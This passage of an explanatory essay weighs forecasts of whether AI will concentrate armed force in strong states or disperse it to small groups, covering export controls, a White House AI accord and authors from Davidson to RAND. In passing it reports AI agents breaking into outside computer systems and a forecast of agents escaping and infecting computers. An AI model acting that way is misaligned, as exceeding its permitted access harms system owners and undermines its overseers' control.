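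Anthropic kept its restrictions but could not stop the Pentagon from turning to other suppliers. If four companies could supply a suitable model, and each independently had an even chance of refusing a particular use, all four would refuse only one time in 16. In practice, each refusal makes the contract more attractive to the remaining companies. A single company can therefore rarely stop a large state from using AI in a particular way, unless its model is far better than any other. It can much more easily refuse a small state that has no other supplier.

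### What states can do to companies

Of the other ways governments can control AI companies, export controls affect foreign competitors most directly. American rules forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although LaC News24 notes that they do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely. The controls limit how many models China can train and run at once, but they have not kept Chinese developers from publishing models that are only months behind. Vision of Humanity points out that export controls do not cover open-weight models.

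In an emergency, a government may be able to order a company to work for it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US president to make companies put government orders first. During the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Act but chose the designation instead. Nobody has tested in court whether the Act could compel a developer to remove restrictions from a model. China has broader powers, since its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work.

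An AI company would find it hard to become an independent military power, even if its chief executive tried to use the hidden loyalties discussed earlier, because its staff, bank accounts and data centres are all within reach of some government. The company can still bargain well, because a government that seized its data centres would need the engineers who run them, and they could resign.

Ordinary law has so far done little to settle who may use AI for armed force. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the US government examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The scheme reportedly does not cover open models.

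On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and two executives of the military software company Palantir attended but did not sign. The signatories promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from entering computer systems without permission.

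The accord is not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also sets no common test and appoints no government auditor, so each company can choose who inspects it. The accord might make it harder for armed groups to misuse closed models, but it leaves the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon to contracts and courts. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around early February 2027.

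No Chinese developer signed the accord, although Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. China's government could probably do more than any other to slow the spread of such models, by ordering those companies to keep future models on their own servers. It would have to weigh such an order against the foreign users and influence that open models bring to its companies.

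## Forecasts of stronger states and of dispersed force

Since the 1990s, writers have predicted how computers will change who holds armed force. Some expect power to pass to small groups and individuals, some expect a few states to become much stronger, and others expect both. Most of the forecasts below date from before 2025, so events up to late 2026 offer a partial test.

### Dispersed force

The boldest forecast is in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and the British journalist William Rees-Mogg. They argued that the technology of violence sets the size of governments. They thought gunpowder had helped large states absorb small ones, and that the microprocessor would reverse this because a few people with computers could do great damage and the rich could use encryption to hide their money from tax collectors. In their account, the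 entry threshold and the scale advantage both fall, a force needs fewer people, and anyone can buy the important technology. They expected states that could neither protect nor tax their citizens to break up into smaller jurisdictions that compete for residents.

If *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) were right, rich states should by now be collecting much less tax, but their taxes still average about a third of GDP, much as they did when it was published. The book did predict digital money, which criminals now use. Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, a commentary in a 2022 series on armed groups, describes how the hacking group DarkSide disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast in 2021 and collected a ransom in cryptocurrency. But the US Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin about a month later. In a preface to the book's 2020 edition, the investor Peter Thiel contrasted encryption,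 which he thought could disperse power, with AI, which he thought could centralise it. If he is right, the book's reasoning about computers in general does not apply to AI.

Cronin's forecast in *Power to the People* concerns the entry threshold more than the scale advantage. She expects that companies selling AI and robotics to the public will unintentionally arm violent groups while governments concentrate on rivalry between great powers. Small groups could then reach distant targets and find supporters without building a large organisation. Armed drones have spread to hundreds of groups, as her theory predicts, but AI has played little part in that spread, and a few companies keep the most capable models to themselves. Cronin wrote the book before ChatGPT was released, and she acknowledged in her reply to reviewers in ISSF's roundtable that the subject needed more work.

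Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, applied a similar argument to AI. She pointed out that nuclear weapons have stayed with states because they require large sums, scarce materials and specialised scientists, and because the states that own them try to stop others from getting them. AI needs much less money, some of its algorithms are public, and most of its development is civilian. The cost of accurately classifying 10,000 images by computer had already fallen steeply. She therefore expected AI to lower the barrier to entry and make up for a group's lack of money and expertise in drone attacks, hacking and disinformation.

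Kreps knew of no attack by a fully autonomous drone, but she considered it almost inevitable that non-state actors would make more use of drones and autonomy. Five years later, drones have spread among these groups as she expected, but human pilots still fly nearly all of their attack drones. *Cascading chaos* had already argued, more cautiously, that drones "did not need AI" to spread and that AI would make attacks more efficient and lethal.

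Kreps doubted that governments could enforce a ban, and proposed that manufacturers program drones to stay out of certain areas. That defence weakened in the United States in January 2025, when DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped blocking flights into restricted areas there and began showing pilots a warning instead. In a more recent chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that great powers would be safer if they reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, quickly and fairly openly, because they are more likely to misjudge rivals whose progress they cannot see. The chapter does not discuss armed groups.

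The most recent forecast of dispersed force is also the most limited. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Brian Fishman (2026) predicts that terrorists will carry out attacks with partly or fully autonomous weapons "within the next few years". He wrote the essay, mostly in late 2024, as an executive of Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies, and he disclosed that commercial interest. He later gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry for OpenAI.

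Fishman accepts that states and large firms will keep the most powerful AI, but he thinks terrorists do not need it. An army that lets a weapon choose its own targets risks wasting an expensive system or killing the wrong people, and either could do the army serious harm. A group that wants to attack civilians may not care exactly whom it kills. An open model that can tell vehicles apart by size, or people by their clothing, could be good enough for such an attack, even if it were of little use at the Ukrainian front, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures.

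His deadline has not passed, so the absence of such attacks in the Sahel, Colombia or Mexico is only weak evidence against his forecast. Adoption has also been slow before. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and about three years later the group was using it in earnest. CSIS expects a more gradual change, in which extremists use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. It notes that they tend to adapt technology more than invent it, as when the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023.

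### Stronger states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected that huge numbers of copies would then speed up AI research, and that a lead of a year or two over other countries could become decisive in war. He compared a war fought with such a lead to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq's large army after about 100 hours of ground fighting.

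His premises are almost the reverse of Davidson and Rees-Mogg's. He assumes that the best AI will become so expensive that only a few countries can afford it, that the advantage of scale will grow enormously, and that machines will replace many of the people a military power needs. Access will stay limited if developers protect their models from theft, and he expected the US government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028.

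Aschenbrenner has been right about the size of computing clusters. He projected one that would use about a gigawatt around 2026, and Amazon's site in Indiana now has roughly that much power for its computers. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to profit from such predictions. The political part of his forecast looks weaker. The US government still relies on private developers, has fought one of them in court, and examines new models only under a voluntary scheme. Chinese companies give away models that are only months behind. His military claim is still untested because no country has the kind of AI he described.

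The political scientist James Fearon raises a more basic objection in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Even a country with much better AI could not be sure of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. It could never rehearse the attack realistically, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Invading a nuclear power would therefore remain unsafe, even with superior conventional forces. Fearon's argument does not apply to rebel groups, which have no nuclear weapons, so AI could greatly increase a state's advantage over rebels while changing the balance between nuclear powers much less.

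*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that several strong states will restrain one another. If one country tried to gain control of AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyber attacks or even strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also expect AI to make it easier for terrorists to carry out a catastrophic attack, so they want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from such groups, much as nuclear material is guarded.

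Their forecast implies tighter control of chips and models, and threats against rival projects, by late 2026. Controls on chips exist, and developers have restricted some of their strongest cyber models, but no comparable control covers open-weight models. The sabotage is harder to check. The introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues notes that attackers could keep a cyber attack or act of sabotage secret, which also makes them hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

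### Both at once

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued that AI and biotechnology would concentrate and disperse power at the same time. Companies and surveillance states would gain from scale, while cheap tools would let small groups provide their own services and weapons, somewhat as Hezbollah does in Lebanon. Machines would do more of the work in both large and small organisations. Suleyman doubted that governments could contain technologies with so many uses, but he thought they had to try. He has since joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business.

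The concentration of power is visible in the spending on data centres, and its dispersal in the spread of armed drones. But Suleyman's forecast would fit almost any outcome unless one trend completely displaced the other. To make it useful, he would have to specify which kinds of power will concentrate and which will disperse.

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, rebuild their homes with thicker walls, or create an authority strong enough to inspect everyone's glasses. If dangerous uses of AI spread faster than defences against them, Hammond expects a similar choice between a surveillance state and the collapse of public authority.

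Hammond cites a study of the US government between 1817 and 1905, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. AI makes monitoring easier still, so it could also enlarge states. Yet he expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, because constitutions limit what those governments may monitor and private companies adopt AI sooner. People would then turn to gated communities and private cities for protection, and accept searches there as they already do at airports.

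In his third essay, Hammond gives a timeline for this future, assuming the US government hardly changes. He predicted that between 2024 and 2027 most online content would become synthetic, software agents would escape and infect computers, and governments around the world would rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. Taxes would decline in the early 2030s. By the 2040s, private cities would run their own checkpoints, while militias and drug cartels threatened people who lived outside those cities.

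AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, which partly fits the early predictions, but private companies still own the largest American data centres. Even if all the early predictions came true, they would be weak evidence about the militias forecast for the 2040s, which depend on later developments such as cheap general-purpose robots and a collapse in tax revenue. Hammond has also softened the forecast. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) presents a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan" as two risks and does not treat fragmentation as the default.

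*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, describes eight scenarios rather than choosing between the two futures. The scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and in who gains power from it. The researchers tested and revised them through 26 interviews. They chose the scenarios for their importance, not their likelihood, and say the scenarios are not predictions.

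The "Wild Frontier" scenario comes closest to dispersed force. AGI is cheap, export controls fail, and developers publish the best models or have them stolen. Armed groups and criminals gain new abilities, and governments exhaust their resources responding to them. In "The New '90s", the United States keeps a lead of more than a year and decides who may use its AI. In "Cold War 2", force stays concentrated even though several actors could in principle build AGI, because it costs so much that only the United States and China become leading powers. In late 2026, each assumption about cost is partly true, since the best models are very expensive to train but fairly good ones are free to copy.

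### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Main premise | Expected sign | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg | Computers favour small forces and hide wealth from taxes | States lose revenue and break up | Criminals collect ransoms in digital money | Rich states still collect about a third of GDP |
| Cronin | Technology sold to the public reaches violent groups | Groups adapt civilian products | Hundreds of groups have used armed drones | AI explains little of this, and companies keep the best models |
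| Kreps | Cheap AI makes up for a lack of money and expertise | Groups use more autonomous weapons | Drones have spread, and plotters use chatbots | People still pilot nearly all the drones |
| Fishman | Imprecise targeting is good enough for terrorists | Attacks with autonomous weapons within a few years | Suitable models are free to download | No group in the Sahel, Colombia or Mexico is known to have such a weapon |
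| Aschenbrenner | A short lead in AI becomes a decisive military lead | A one-gigawatt cluster around 2026, a government project by 2028 | The largest site has about one gigawatt | Open models are months behind, and private companies still lead |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Rivals sabotage bids for dominance, and states can keep AI from terrorists | Threats to rival projects, tighter control of chips and models | Export controls and restricted cyber models | Anyone can download strong open models |
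| Suleyman | AI concentrates and disperses power together | Companies, states and small groups all gain | Huge data centres and cheap drones | Few outcomes could count against it |
| Hammond | Private users adopt AI faster than governments | Escaped agents and nationalised computing by 2027 | AI agents broke into outside systems | Private companies own the largest US data centres |
| Pavel and colleagues | The cost and spread of AGI shape who gains | Different in each scenario | Training is expensive but copying is cheap | They offer illustrations, so events cannot refute them |

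Much of the apparent disagreement between these forecasts arises because they cover different dates and different subjects. Their authors do disagree about a few premises, and settling those would change which forecasts are believable.

### Whether defence keeps pace

Pavel and colleagues link the balance between attack and defence to how widely governments let AI spread. In a scenario led by a coalition of democracies, defensive uses of AI keep up with offensive ones, so people can safely use it widely. In "The New '90s", AI finds flaws in software much more easily than it repairs them, and the US government takes direct control. An advantage for attackers could therefore strengthen a state that reacts in time. Hammond also fears that governments would take control, but thinks slow ones could collapse instead. He would speed up defensive AI to avoid both outcomes.

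Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more pessimistic about power grids, water systems and other essential services, because their operators often take years to repair known flaws in old software. Even if AI found a repair in minutes, the operator could still have to wait for a safe time to switch the system off. This argument is convincing for systems that must run constantly, but it applies less to a browser or an AI company's own servers, which engineers can update quickly.

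Whether a government can defend against drones depends largely on how many places it must protect. Suppose that nets and detectors cost $10,000 per site. Equipping 200 military bases would cost $2 million, but equipping 100,000 schools, markets and stations would cost $1 billion, plus the wages of people to monitor the detectors. Cronin and Fishman could therefore be right about attacks on civilians even if armies learn to protect their bases.

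Fishman recommends protecting likely targets with physical barriers and electronic countermeasures. Barriers should work against any small drone, but electronic countermeasures would be least effective against the fully autonomous weapons he warns about, because these don't need a link to a pilot. Jamming could still work if they rely on satellite navigation or another signal that a defender can disrupt.

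### Whether the strongest models stay restricted

Aschenbrenner, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, wants governments and companies to guard the strongest models closely. Suleyman doubts that they can do so for long, and the "Wild Frontier" assumes that they fail. So far, restrictions have delayed the spread of AI more than they have prevented it, since open models trail the best closed ones by several months.

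Theft could shorten the delay. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that leading developers are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models. He adds that such a state would then be limited mainly by its computing power for adapting and running them. Theft would therefore help China or Russia much more than a rebel group, unless the thief passed a model on. It would undermine Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single dominant country, but not the broader claim that AI strengthens states.

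Predictions that many states will acquire a weapon can also prompt governments to prevent its spread. Pavel and colleagues compare the "Wild Frontier" with American fears in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test, that many more states would soon have the bomb. Only nine have it today, partly because governments responded with treaties, inspections and security guarantees. Controls on AI would have to take effect before a developer publishes a model.

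Fishman's argument holds even if the strongest models stay secret, because it requires only a model that can pick out a crowd or a type of vehicle. Kreps's broader claim that AI can make up for a lack of expertise depends more on how capable the available models are. Brundage expected AI to make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025, but the laboratory trial of that summer's models showed little sign of such a change.

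### Whether software can replace organisation

Hammond expects that by the early 2030s three people could run a company worth billions of dollars with teams of AI agents. He assumes that these agents will not shirk and will be easy to monitor, which would save much of the time managers now spend checking that people do what they promised. A few people could likewise run an armed group that used software for its planning, accounts and supply. Aschenbrenner makes a similar assumption on a much larger scale, with AI systems doing the work of whole research institutes.

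If both are right, automation helps everyone who has capable AI, and the advantage goes to whoever can run the most copies. A small group might manage a campaign that once required a large staff, but a state could manage thousands of operations at once. Automated organisation would therefore make it easier for small groups to enter and could also increase the advantage of scale, which is close to what Suleyman predicts.

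Bullock and colleagues describe a case that counts against quick automation. A government tested a system for detecting tax fraud, and inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. The tax department still responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. An AI agent might have sent letters itself, but only if officials had authorized it to.

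An armed group can give software that authority faster than a tax office can, because it does not have to satisfy unions, courts or procurement rules. It would still have to give the software accurate information. Fishman and Cronin rely little on this premise, because a few attackers need hardly any organisation. Davidson and Rees-Mogg rely on it much more, since a small jurisdiction that replaced a state would have to keep order and settle disputes every day.

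### Forecasts about different levels of violence

Fishman and Aschenbrenner could both be right, although their forecasts seem to contradict each other. Fishman predicts that small groups will carry out more precise attacks on civilians, while Aschenbrenner predicts which states would win a major war. A state with overwhelming military power could still fail to stop a drone attack on a street market.

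Fearon holds both views. He expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring great powers from invading one another, and thinks the main danger is small groups using AI to make weapons of mass destruction or turn people against their governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine the two views similarly, so they pair deterrence between states with controls to keep AI from terrorists.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expect rich states to lose the ability to tax and protect their citizens, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the leading ones to become more powerful than any state before them. The two forecasts cannot both be right about the United States in 2040, but they could be right about different countries. Hammond expects the world to divide in this way, into police states and monarchies, failed states, and open societies whose governments use AI well. He doubts that the failed states would last, because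 he expects strong neighbours to use AI to conquer them.
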